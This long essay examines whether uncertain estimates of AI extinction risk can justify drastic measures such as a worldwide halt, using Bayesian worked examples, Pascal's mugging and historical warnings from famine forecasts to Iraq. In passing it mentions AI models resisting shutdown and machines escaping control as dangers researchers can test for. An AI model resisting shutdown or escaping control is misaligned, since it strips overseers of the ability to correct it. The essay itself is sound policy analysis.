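An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to calculate how often large ones should happen. Nobody has a comparable record or theory for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters therefore have to guess, and their guesses vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting spent months trying to persuade each other.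 The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 per cent, while a quarter of the forecasters gave almost zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think we can use track records to decide whom to trust. They imagine a forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95 per cent sure that the first would score higher. So a forecaster could report every one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred without anybody noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who worry about it are more likely to take up forecasting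 or AI safety.

They combine this with the principle from political philosophy that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They also predict that restrictions would probably increase the risk.

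Narayanan and Kapoor come close to backward inference in one passage, where they warn that governments that took even a 1 per cent risk seriously in a cost-benefit calculation would have to consider drastic steps such as stopping AI development. But they use the warning only to explain why the quality of the estimates matters, and their objections to the estimates don't depend on it.

Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than limit who can build powerful systems, and they argue that drastic measures would do a lot of harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

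### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

A government can refuse to name a probability, but it still has to decide what to do. If a halt is worth taking when the risk is above 5 per cent, a government that rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that. A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. The same reader asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk turns out to be negligible, but not if it turns out to be high.

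Some decision rules don't use probabilities, but they don't necessarily favour carrying on as we are. The statistician Abraham Wald suggested choosing the option with the least bad worst case, a rule known as *minimax*. In the table, the worst case is 810 with a halt and 1,000 without one, so a person following minimax would choose a halt. They would do so even if the halt removed only a fiftieth of the risk, since its worst case would then be 990. Jeffrey thought the rule extremely pessimistic, because a person who follows it behaves as if nature were a malevolent opponent. Few people would want to make AI policy this way, but if we knew nothing about the probability, we couldn't assume that it was too low to justify a halt.

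Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. Bayesians treat a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something, so they can assign one to an event that has never happened. This only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who largely agree that unique events can be given probabilities but deny that such estimates can justify restricting people who have good reason to disagree with the estimates.

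In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, thinks that probabilities for long-term or unique events can be useful for policy. According to a summary of the essay, they let us check who has predicted AI progress well, and they work alongside other tools such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI progress, but they doubt that somebody who is good at predicting test scores will be good at predicting extinction. This doubt is fair, because skill at forecasting one kind of event, such as the weather, may not carry over to another, such as earthquakes.

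Their argument about track records is weaker when the disputed probabilities are larger. By their own formula, if a forecaster never went below 10 per cent, her track record would reveal the habit after about ten thousand forecasts, rather than a hundred million. That is still more than most people will ever make, but no longer an absurd number. Many arguments about a halt concern whether the risk is nearer 1 per cent or 10, not whether it is one in a million.

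Unreliable estimates also matter less in some decisions than in others. The median AI expert and the median forecaster in the tournament would both support a cheap measure with a threshold of 0.1 per cent and oppose an expensive one with a threshold of 20 per cent. Their disagreement matters only when the threshold is between 0.38 and 3 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue less convincingly about the burden of proof. They list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the danger but leave out reasons why they might underestimate it, because only high estimates are used to defend restrictions on freedom. Correcting for biases in only one direction will probably produce the wrong estimate. If we value freedom, we should count its loss as part of *C*, which raises the threshold. If we also let that loss lower *p*, we count it twice and again let the drawbacks of the remedy change our estimate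 of the danger.

Their political principle is also harder to apply than it looks. A government that allows companies to build dangerous systems also acts on a controversial belief, that the risk to everyone else is acceptably small. A liberal can reply that stopping people requires more justification than leaving them alone. This reply is convincing when people mainly endanger themselves, as in climbing a mountain, but less convincing when they endanger others, as in storing explosives in a block of flats.

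### Pascal's mugging

Under the formula, a large enough loss justifies acting on a very small probability. If the loss is infinite, any measure with some chance of helping is worth any finite sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God even if he probably doesn't exist, because we would otherwise risk an eternity in hell. They think similar reasoning has convinced some people that AI should be society's top priority.

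Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) shows that finite numbers can cause the same trouble. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a much larger reward, produced by magic. Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying, but however small a probability Pascal gives, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for it. Pascal always chooses the option with the highest expected value, so he hands over his wallet. In Yudkowsky's 2007 version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it.

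Robin Hanson proposed that the more people are supposedly at your mercy, the less likely you should think it is that they really are. If one person holds the fate of a million others, only about one person in a million can be in that position. So before you look at any other evidence, you should put the chance that you are that person at about one in a million at most. A mugger who claims a thousand times as many victims makes his story a thousand times less likely, so he gains nothing by raising the number.

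This may be the best case for doubting a claim because of how much depends on it. But Hanson's rule differs from backward inference because it takes no account of what the mugger wants. His story would be just as unlikely if he asked for a penny. The rule also applies to claims about one person's power over many others, and the claim that AI could kill eight billion people doesn't imply that any one person can decide whether it will. The rule works better against someone's claim that his own donation will settle the fate of trillions of future people. Even then, evidence can outweigh a low starting probability. Kennedy and Khrushchev did have power over hundreds of millions of lives in 1962, and it would have been disastrous if either had dismissed the idea because so few people ever have such power.

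Pascal's mugging depends on a probability so small that only an enormous reward can make it matter. Estimates of several per cent are far larger than that. In the example with a 5 per cent threshold, the catastrophe was only a hundred times as bad as the halt. People insure their homes against fire when the yearly risk is perhaps one in several hundred, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. The expert forecasters' median of 0.38 per cent is about one in 260. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that is about thirty million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

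A critic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a trillion can fairly call the argument a Pascal's mugging. But he then has to justify that estimate, which will be very difficult if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how little anyone can know.

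## How much a rejected conclusion can lower the probability of the danger

Defenders of backward inference are right that if a conclusion follows from two premises, learning that it is false should make us less sure of each premise, unless we were already certain about one. But as their critics point out, this may hardly change how likely we think the danger is. We can calculate how far our estimate should fall, which depends on how sure we were of the bridging premise.

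### A worked example

When we learn something new, we can discard the possibilities it rules out and see how likely the danger is among those that remain. The result is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another.

Call the danger premise D and the bridging premise B. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that D is true. (This isn't a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, because D says only that there is a substantial chance of one.) She is 80 per cent sure of B for a worldwide halt. She also thinks D and B are *independent*, meaning that finding out about one would tell her nothing about the other. Out of a hundred equally likely cases, her opinions give these numbers:

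| | B true | B false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D true | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| D false | 56 | 14 | 70 |

Let's assume that a halt would be right only in the 24 cases where D and B are both true, setting aside other reasons for one, such as protecting jobs. The senator now learns for certain that we ought not to halt AI. That rules out those 24 cases and leaves 76. D is true in 6 of them, so her confidence in D should fall from 30 per cent to 6/76, or about 8 per cent. B is true in 56 of them, so her confidence in B should fall only from 80 per cent to about 74 per cent.

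If she had been only 30 per cent sure of B, both premises would have been true in 9 of the 100 cases. Ruling these out leaves 91, and D is true in 21 of them, so her estimate of D would have fallen only to about 23 per cent.

Suppose instead that she learns that B is false, perhaps because engineers show that inspectors could never find a hidden data centre. This leaves the 20 cases in the "B false" column. D is true in 6 of them, or 30 per cent, which is the same probability she started with. She should stop supporting a halt but remain as worried about AI as before.

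The next table shows what happens to an estimate of 30 per cent when someone learns for certain that a halt would be wrong.

| Earlier confidence in B | New estimate of D |
|---|---|
| 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

The senator needs to be about 59 per cent sure of B for the news to halve her estimate, and about 93 per cent sure for it to cut the estimate to a tenth. That is a lot of confidence in a claim with three parts. If she is 80 per cent sure of each part (that a halt would be effective, that it would be permissible, and that it would be worth the losses it would cause), and the parts are independent, she should be only 51 per cent sure of B. To be 93 per cent sure of B, she would have to be nearly 98 per cent sure of each part, and people that sure are probably already campaigning for a halt.

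She is also unlikely to learn for certain that a halt would be wrong. Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for uncertain evidence, which averages the probability of D over the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one now is. Suppose the senator becomes 90 per cent sure that a halt would be wrong. D has a probability of about 8 per cent if a halt would be wrong, and must be true if a halt would be right. Her new estimate is therefore about 17 per cent (0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 100%).

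### Which premise to blame

Physicists have a similar problem when a prediction fails. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that they never test a hypothesis on its own, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed" (Duhem, quoted in Gershman, 2018, *How to never be wrong*).

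After astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781, they found that its orbit didn't fit Newton's theory of gravity. Either the theory or their assumption that they knew about all the planets could be wrong. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each worked out that the gravity of an unseen planet would explain the orbit, and a year later astronomers saw Neptune through a telescope. Le Verrier then proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury's orbit also didn't quite fit the theory. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually showed that this time Newton's theory was wrong.

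Gershman shares out the blame with a formula that the philosopher Michael Strevens derived in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001). Applied to AI, it is

P(D given that the conclusion is false) = P(D) × (1 − b) / (1 − P(D) × b),

where *b* is how likely we think B is, supposing that D is true. With the senator's figures, this is 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.76, or 8 per cent again.

When we reject a conclusion, the premise we were less sure of loses more of its probability. Suppose an astronomer in 1845 was 95 per cent sure of Newton's theory and 50 per cent sure that there were no more planets to find. Uranus was not following its predicted orbit, which should have lowered his confidence in Newton's theory to about 90 per cent and his confidence that there were no more planets to about 5 per cent.

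Gershman stresses that protecting a well-supported belief in this way is not motivated reasoning. The same is true of someone who fears AI, hears that his view leads to airstrikes on data centres, and gives up the bridging premise. If he has better evidence for the danger than for the airstrikes, he ought to do this, even though it can look like an excuse. Someone with better evidence for the bridging premise ought to keep it and give up his belief in the danger.

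But the formula doesn't determine how sure either of them should be in the first place. Deborah Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that this approach fails to solve Duhem's problem, and that scientists often solve it by testing their assumptions separately. Le Verrier felt sure of both the planets he predicted, and only a search of the sky could show that he was right about one of them.

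We can do some of this for AI. Researchers can test whether models resist shutdown, and governments can test whether inspectors can find hidden chips. Neither test would settle the premise it addresses, but each addresses only one of the two premises.

### Where a reason could come from

The senator's calculation assumes that someone has simply told her the right answer about a halt. In practice, she would need a reason to think a halt wrong, and not every reason affects her estimate of the danger in the way Strevens's formula describes. The formula works only if the news affects the probability of D solely by showing that D and B are not both true.

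A rejected conclusion can lower the probability of the danger. Suppose a vet finds a lump on a dog and tells the owner there is a 30 per cent chance it is cancer. Two days later, the receptionist rings to say that the vet has seen the test results and advises against an operation, but she doesn't know why. If the dog is young and healthy, the owner can be very relieved, because the vet would probably have operated on a cancer. If the dog is fifteen and has a weak heart, the owner should be only slightly relieved, because the vet may have decided that it wouldn't survive the anaesthetic.

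The owner is right to reason backward, as the swimmer did when she trusted the lifeguard. But she no longer needs the inference once the vet explains his reasons. If he says the lump is harmless, she has direct evidence about it. If he says the dog's heart is too weak for any operation, the chance of cancer goes back to 30 per cent.

Expert testimony about AI could work the same way, provided the experts had studied the danger and would recommend a halt if it were real. But expert committees usually publish their reasons. A vote against a halt because China would cheat shouldn't lower our estimate of the probability of the danger. If the committee instead thinks developers can control their systems, we should look at its evidence for that.

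*Moral intuition* is a less promising source. Evidence should lower our estimate of a danger only if we would be less likely to have it if the danger were real. A silent smoke alarm is reassuring because it would probably go off in a fire. But someone who is horrified by the idea of bombing a data centre would presumably be just as horrified if the machines inside were about to escape, so her horror doesn't lower the probability of the danger. It counts at most against B. Van Inwagen's argument against determinism raises the similar question of whether we would feel any less responsible for what we do if determinism were true.

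### Experience of emergency powers

People who oppose a halt often argue from history that governments tend to abuse emergency powers, and a good deal of evidence supports this claim.

Nine out of ten national constitutions have rules for emergencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, studied natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on the extra powers it gives the government in an emergency, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property and censoring the press. Although these powers are meant to save lives, more people died where the constitution gave the government more of them, even after accounting for the number of people each disaster affected. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.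 Rafael Trujillo did so in the Dominican Republic in the early 1930s, when he imposed martial law and "emergency taxes" after a hurricane. He went on to rule as a dictator for decades.

Governments behaved in much the same way during the Covid-19 pandemic. By 10 May 2020, 99 of them had declared a state of emergency. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that political self-interest largely explained these decisions, and that many governments used the pandemic as an excuse to restrict the press. Bjørnskov and Voigt also cite their earlier finding that countries that declare an emergency after a terrorist attack are more likely to suffer further attacks.

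Emergencies seem to be bad for democracy too. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, examined sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the figure at 75 per cent. Some of these democracies may already have been in trouble, though, so the emergency may have been a symptom of their decline as well as a cause.

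Other evidence is more encouraging, and suggests that a government can respond to a serious danger without taking unlimited power. In *Pandemic Backsliding*, a briefing from April 2020, Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz judged that 48 countries were at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic. One was Hungary, where parliament had let Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely. But 47 other countries had responded to the same virus without endangering democratic standards. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that more democratic countries tended to have fewer excess deaths. This is only a correlation, but it is some evidence against the view that coercion works better than debate.

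An AI treaty would differ in many ways from a national state of emergency, but its supporters should take this history seriously, because somebody would have to enforce the treaty at home, possibly for decades. The history is a reason to doubt B, or at least to insist on time limits and oversight by parliaments and courts, but it is hardly ever a reason to doubt D. The hurricane that helped Trujillo was real. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, courts forced some governments to withdraw quarantine and testing rules that were useful against the virus. Those rulings did not make the virus less infectious.

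Suppose this history lowers the senator's confidence in B from 80 per cent to 30. In terms of the threshold formula, she has raised her estimate of how much harm a halt would do, or lowered her estimate of how much risk it would remove. Her probability that a halt would be right should fall from 24 per cent to 9, but her estimate of D should stay at 30 per cent.

After reading the history, she also has less reason to lower her estimate of D if she later rejects a halt. If she learned for certain that a halt would be wrong, her estimate would fall only to 23 per cent, whereas it would have fallen to 8 per cent before she read about Trujillo. So a critic who argues that a halt would lead to tyranny, and that the danger must therefore be imaginary, weakens his own argument, because the stronger his case for tyranny, the less reason his rejection of the halt gives anyone to think that AI is safe.

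The history of emergency powers matters to D in one way. A government that uses real disasters as a pretext might also invent a threat, so we should be wary when a president announces a new danger and asks for new powers in the same speech. Bjørnskov and Voigt chose natural disasters partly because governments don't cause them. But most people who warn about AI would not hold the new powers themselves. Even if they would, their warnings would only be weaker evidence of danger, like the engineer's warning about the flood.

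### Circular confidence

An economist thinks AI is very probably safe and puts the probability of D at 5 per cent. He is 80 per cent sure of B, so he thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that we ought to halt AI and a 96 per cent chance that a halt would be wrong. He tells his friends that a halt is "obviously wrong". When one of them shows him the argument for a halt, he replies that since a halt is obviously wrong and B is probably true, D must be even less likely than he thought.

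If he treats the wrongness of a halt as certain, his estimate of D falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but only because he has rounded 96 per cent up to 100 without learning anything new. If he keeps the 96 per cent and uses Jeffrey's rule, his estimate of D stays at 5 per cent.

We can call this mistake *circular confidence*. The economist is sure a halt would be wrong because he thinks the danger is small, then uses that certainty as evidence that the danger is small. A campaigner makes the same mistake if she is sure a halt is right because she thinks AI is deadly, then cites the need for a halt as proof that AI is deadly.

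The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) illustrates this kind of circularity with an example from Crispin Wright. Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable twins. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, conclude that she is Jessica, and infer that she isn't Jocelyn. The inference is valid, but it gives you no new reason to think that she isn't Jocelyn, because her looks show that she is Jessica only if you have already ruled out Jocelyn on other grounds. But if her passport identifies her as Jessica, you can infer that she isn't Jocelyn even if you had no idea beforehand which twin she was.

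The economist needs something like the passport, a reason for rejecting a halt that is independent of his view of AI. If he says he has good evidence that AI is safe, he should present it, and he can leave the halt out of the argument. In another of Wright's examples, someone sees Jones kick a ball between the posts, concludes that Jones has scored, and infers that a game of soccer is taking place. But the kick was already enough to show that people were playing soccer, whether or not the goal counted.

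It is hard to find an equivalent of the passport for AI, because people who reject a halt usually either assume that the danger is small or think a halt would be wrong even if the danger were real. The second view is a reason to reject B. The dog's owner avoids both problems because she heard from someone who had seen the test results. No test result for AI settles the question in the same way, so anyone who relies on an expert's rejection of a halt also needs to ask how the expert could know.

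### If the premises are connected

The senator treated D and B as independent, but a critic may object that they aren't. If anyone could build a superintelligence with a few hundred laptops, AI would be more dangerous, because nobody could monitor everyone who might build one, and a ban would be less likely to work. In that case, B would be less likely if D were true. But D could also make B more likely. If AI is dangerous, weaker systems may cause some alarming accidents first, and frightened governments may be more willing to cooperate.

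Strevens's formula allows for this, because *b* is the probability of B *given that D is true*. Suppose the senator still puts D at 30 per cent and B at 80 per cent overall. If she is 95 per cent sure of B given D, learning that a halt would be wrong lowers her estimate of D to 2 per cent. If she is only 50 per cent sure of B given D, her estimate falls to 18 per cent.

A connection also means that learning that B is false can change her estimate of D. If she would be only 50 per cent sure of B were D true, then D is true and B is false in 15 cases out of a hundred. B is false in 20 cases altogether, so learning that it is false should *raise* her estimate of D from 30 per cent to 75 per cent. For example, if she learned that a ban can't work because anyone could build the AI, she would have reason to think the danger more likely.

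If the figure were 95 per cent, however, her estimate of D would fall to about 8 per cent when she learned that B was false. So evidence that a measure wouldn't work can sometimes be evidence that the danger isn't real. A critic who argues this way has to explain why the measure would probably work if the danger were real. But many of the usual objections to a halt, such as cheating by rival states and the spread of cheap computing power, seem at least as likely to apply if AI is dangerous as if it isn't.

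### Conditions for a sound backward inference

A person can reasonably lower their estimate of the danger because they reject a drastic measure if they meet these conditions:

1. They have one particular measure in mind, and their reason shows that we ought not to take it. It isn't enough that they would hate it.
2. Before they learned of that reason, they were confident that the measure would be right if the danger were real. The less confident they were, the less their estimate should fall.
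3. They would still have the reason if they had no opinion about how dangerous AI is.
4. They would be less likely to have the reason if the danger were real. The vet's advice passes this test, and horror at an airstrike doesn't.
5. They lower their estimate only as far as their confidence in the reason allows, and they stay open to direct evidence. If a second test shows that the lump is cancer after all, the dog's owner should believe it, and conclude that the vet had some other reason for not operating.

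## Whether warnings that demanded drastic action have usually been wrong

Rejecting an argument for AI risk because of what it would require is sound only if there is an independent reason for doing so, and history might provide one. If warnings that called for drastic measures had usually been false alarms, a critic could treat the call for a worldwide halt as a reason to doubt the danger of AI, even without an opinion about AI itself. Bank clerks reason this way when they suspect fraud because a caller wants all his savings transferred within the hour.

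The clerk's rule works because honest customers seldom make such demands. Suppose a historian collects 100 warnings that called for drastic measures and 100 that called for mild ones, and finds that 25 in each group were true. Most of the warnings were false, but the severity of the remedy doesn't help her pick out the true ones. It would help if, say, 50 of the mild warnings had been true. So a critic who lists drastic warnings that proved false also needs to show that mild warnings were true more often.

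### Five warnings

The table sorts five well-known warnings by whether the danger was real and whether the remedy seems to have influenced people's beliefs about the danger.

| Warning | Was the danger real? | Did the remedy influence belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass famine (1968) | Not on the scale forecast | Unclear |
| Lead in petrol (1920s) | Yes | Probably, among the companies selling it |
| Ozone loss (1974) | Yes | Probably, among the makers of the gases |
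| Swine flu (1976) | No epidemic came | No obvious sign of it |
| Iraqi weapons (2002–03) | No stockpiles | Probably, among officials who wanted a war |

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, made the famine forecast in his book *The Population Bomb*. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He wanted governments to limit births through incentives and penalties, and by compulsion if those failed. Famines in Bangladesh and Ethiopia killed many people that decade, but far fewer than hundreds of millions. According to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), the world's death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023. The share of people in developing countries who were undernourished fell from 37 per cent around 1970 to 8.2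 per cent in 2024.

Several governments used pressure or compulsion to limit births. The Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) quotes the journalist Charles Mann, who found that health workers in Egypt, Pakistan, South Korea and elsewhere were paid according to how many contraceptive coils they inserted. Programmes in Mexico, Peru, Indonesia and other countries sterilised millions of people, often by coercion. India sterilised more than eight million in a single year while Indira Gandhi ruled under a state of emergency. In a separate article with the same title, Demsas (2026) writes that Ehrlich wanted America to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help with coercive sterilisation in India. Ehrlich isn't solely to blame, since India had started its family planning programme in 1952, sixteen years before his book.

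Someone who concluded in 1968 that the famine forecast must be false because forced sterilisation was intolerable would have been right by luck. The forecast failed because farmers grew more food. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely because of new varieties. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, a sympathetic obituary, describes Ehrlich's warnings as overstated but plausible at the time. A critic who wanted to show that they were implausible even then would have done best to examine wheat production.

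The people who dismissed the warning about leaded petrol were wrong. In 1924 five workers died after handling tetraethyl lead, a new petrol additive, at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. At a government conference the next year, an executive of the company that sold the additive called it an "apparent gift of God" and argued that such fears did not justify giving it up. An official committee then found no good grounds for a ban, though it asked for further study. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990, as the country phased out leaded petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol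 for cars, stopped in 2021.

The executive was right that the additive was useful, but its usefulness did not show that Henderson's warning was wrong. The committee is harder to judge, because it had only a few months of evidence about a poison that builds up over years.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers called this unproven. DuPont, the largest of them, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a hazard to health. In 1985 British scientists reported a drastic thinning of the ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required richer countries only to halve their use of CFCs.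 In March 1988 DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a new scientific review found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, the company agreed to stop making CFCs.

DuPont's response to warnings about CFCs is close to a real-life version of the cheap-remedy test, which asks whether people would accept a warning if acting on it cost them little. The company cut back its search for substitutes around 1980 and resumed it in 1986, and it became more willing to accept limits on CFCs as it got closer to having substitutes to sell. But the evidence of harm was also getting stronger in those years, so we can't tell from the dates alone which of the two made DuPont more willing.

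The swine flu warning was a false alarm that officials had good reason to take seriously. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill in January 1976, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain of flu had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million of the 200 million Americans received the vaccine, and some of them died from its side effects.

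Ford's decision looks better under the threshold formula. The epidemic of 1957 had cost America $7 billion. If the vaccine would have prevented half of such a loss, the programme was worth its financial cost as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 4 per cent. This calculation leaves out the side effects, which were the main reason to prefer a milder response. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials thought they couldn't distribute it quickly enough once people began to fall ill.

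The most violent remedy was the invasion of Iraq. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American and British forces invaded the following March, and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and its aftermath. In 2004 the American-led team that searched the country reported that Iraq had no stockpiles and had given up its nuclear programme in 1991.

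Some people probably accepted that Iraq was a danger because they liked the proposed remedy, an invasion. The minutes of a British government meeting in July 2002 record the head of the intelligence service MI6, just back from Washington, reporting that the Americans were fixing the intelligence and facts around a policy of war. Others judged the danger separately from the remedy. Al Gore, the former vice-president, said that Iraq had secret supplies of biological and chemical weapons, but still argued against rushing to war. He was wrong about the weapons, but his objection to the invasion didn't depend on whether they existed. The direct evidence about the weapons came from UN inspectors, who went back to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles.

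### Two readings of failed warnings

In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that predictions of technological doom have followed a pattern since the First World War. People in Western countries have expected bombers, then nuclear weapons, overpopulation, pollution and global warming, and now AI to destroy civilisation. In his account, intellectuals each time described something that would be fatal if it went far enough, and campaigners then went from saying it was possible to saying it would happen soon. The public lost interest after twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

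Landau-Taylor notes that calls for world government have accompanied each of these fears. In 1932 British members of parliament discussed putting all civil aviation under international control. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told them that only abolishing flying would bring complete disarmament, and that abolishing it was impossible. He expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air.

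By Landau-Taylor's account, Baldwin was wrong, since Europe recovered. But he also estimates that the Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, and a Londoner who had taken Baldwin seriously would have been glad to have a cellar to shelter in. Scoring warnings simply as true or false treats Baldwin's the same as a forecast that was wrong about everything. Landau-Taylor also, oddly, counts pollution among the apocalypses that never came, even though he explains that most rich countries required industry to clean up its waste in the 1970s. The survival of civilisation can't refute the claim that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy it, because no such war has happened.

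Landau-Taylor says we should judge each prediction on its technical merits and believe it only if the argument for it has no missing steps. He doesn't conclude that AI is safe. His advice resembles the distrust of persuasive arguments that makes some people ignore a long chain of reasoning. It is good advice about AI, regardless of what campaigners want done.

Scott Alexander argues that someone who warns that something *might* happen has not made a failed prediction if it doesn't. In "Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument", an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), he imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns him not to take 100 milligrams, because nobody knows whether it is safe. He takes it and is fine. She repeats the warning at 250 milligrams and again at 500, and he is fine both times. He decides that she is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams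 and dies.

A reader of the essay on Astral Codex Ten asked how many doses the patient would have to survive, if the drug were harmless, before the doctor admitted it. Another reader replied with an example. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that something will happen on one of the next thousand days, and you think each day is equally likely. After one uneventful day you should be almost as sure as before, but after 990 you should put the chance at only about 50 per cent.

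The same arithmetic applies to Alexander's doctor. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the drug is harmless up to 1,000 milligrams and a 50 per cent chance that it becomes lethal at some dose below that, with every dose equally likely to be the threshold. Once the patient has survived 500 milligrams, half of the dangerous possibilities are ruled out, and her estimate that there is a lethal dose in the range should fall from 50 per cent to about 33. But the chance that the next 250 milligrams will reach a lethal dose has risen to about 17 per cent, from 12.5 per cent for the first 250. The patient is right that the drug looks safer than it did, but he has more reason than before to be careful about the next increase.

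This depends on her assumption that the lethal dose could be anywhere in the range. If she had thought it was probably below 300 milligrams, his survival at 500 would be strong evidence that the drug was harmless. Similar reasoning applies to warnings about AI. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and developers have gone well past that limit without a catastrophe. This is some evidence that so low a limit isn't necessary, though its strength depends on where one thought the danger began.

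Ehrlich can't use Alexander's defence, because he said the famines would come in the 1970s. Yudkowsky, as Landau-Taylor points out, avoids giving dates for superintelligence, so he can't be wrong about the date, but he also gets no credit when the years pass as he expected. Alexander had used Fidel Castro as an example of a man who would certainly die eventually, though nobody knew when. Another reader of his essay replied that a doctor could have examined Castro, and that an old man in average health is less likely to die this year than his age alone suggests. Researchers can likewise examine today's AI systems for signs of trouble, which should be more informative than counting how many earlier warnings came to nothing.

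### Who chose the cases

Five famous cases can't show how often drastic warnings are true, and another author could easily have picked five others. A reader of Keith Kloor's blog compared people who doubted global warming to people who doubted the Nazi threat in 1936. Kloor (2011), in *Historic Analogies for Climate Change are Beguiling*, replied that one could just as well use the war in Iraq as the analogy.

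Collecting more cases doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, an unpublished manuscript, gathered 71 suggested parallels to the alarm over climate change and kept 26 of them. To be included, an alarm had to predict a human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the environment, have support from experts, politicians and the media, and come with calls for strong action. Green judged that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. Governments acted on 23 of the alarms, and he thought their actions did harm in 20 cases.

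If this were right, it would be the best evidence for the critic. But every alarm on the list came with a call for strong action, so the list has no mild warnings to compare them with. The scoring also looks unreliable. The statistician Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, checked the two cases he knew about. One was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and is thought to cause several thousand cancers a year in America. Green and his co-author Scott Armstrong had scored the radon warning minus one, for a forecast that was wrong in direction, which would mean that the gas is good for people. The other case was power lines. Gelman agreed that they don't seem to cause cancer, but thought that this warning should have scored zero, for "no effect", instead of minus one.

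Hansen and Tickner reached almost the opposite result. They found 88 cases in which somebody claimed that a government had regulated a danger that didn't exist. After checking the science, they accepted the claim in only four: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In about a third of the 88 the risk was real, as with acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain.

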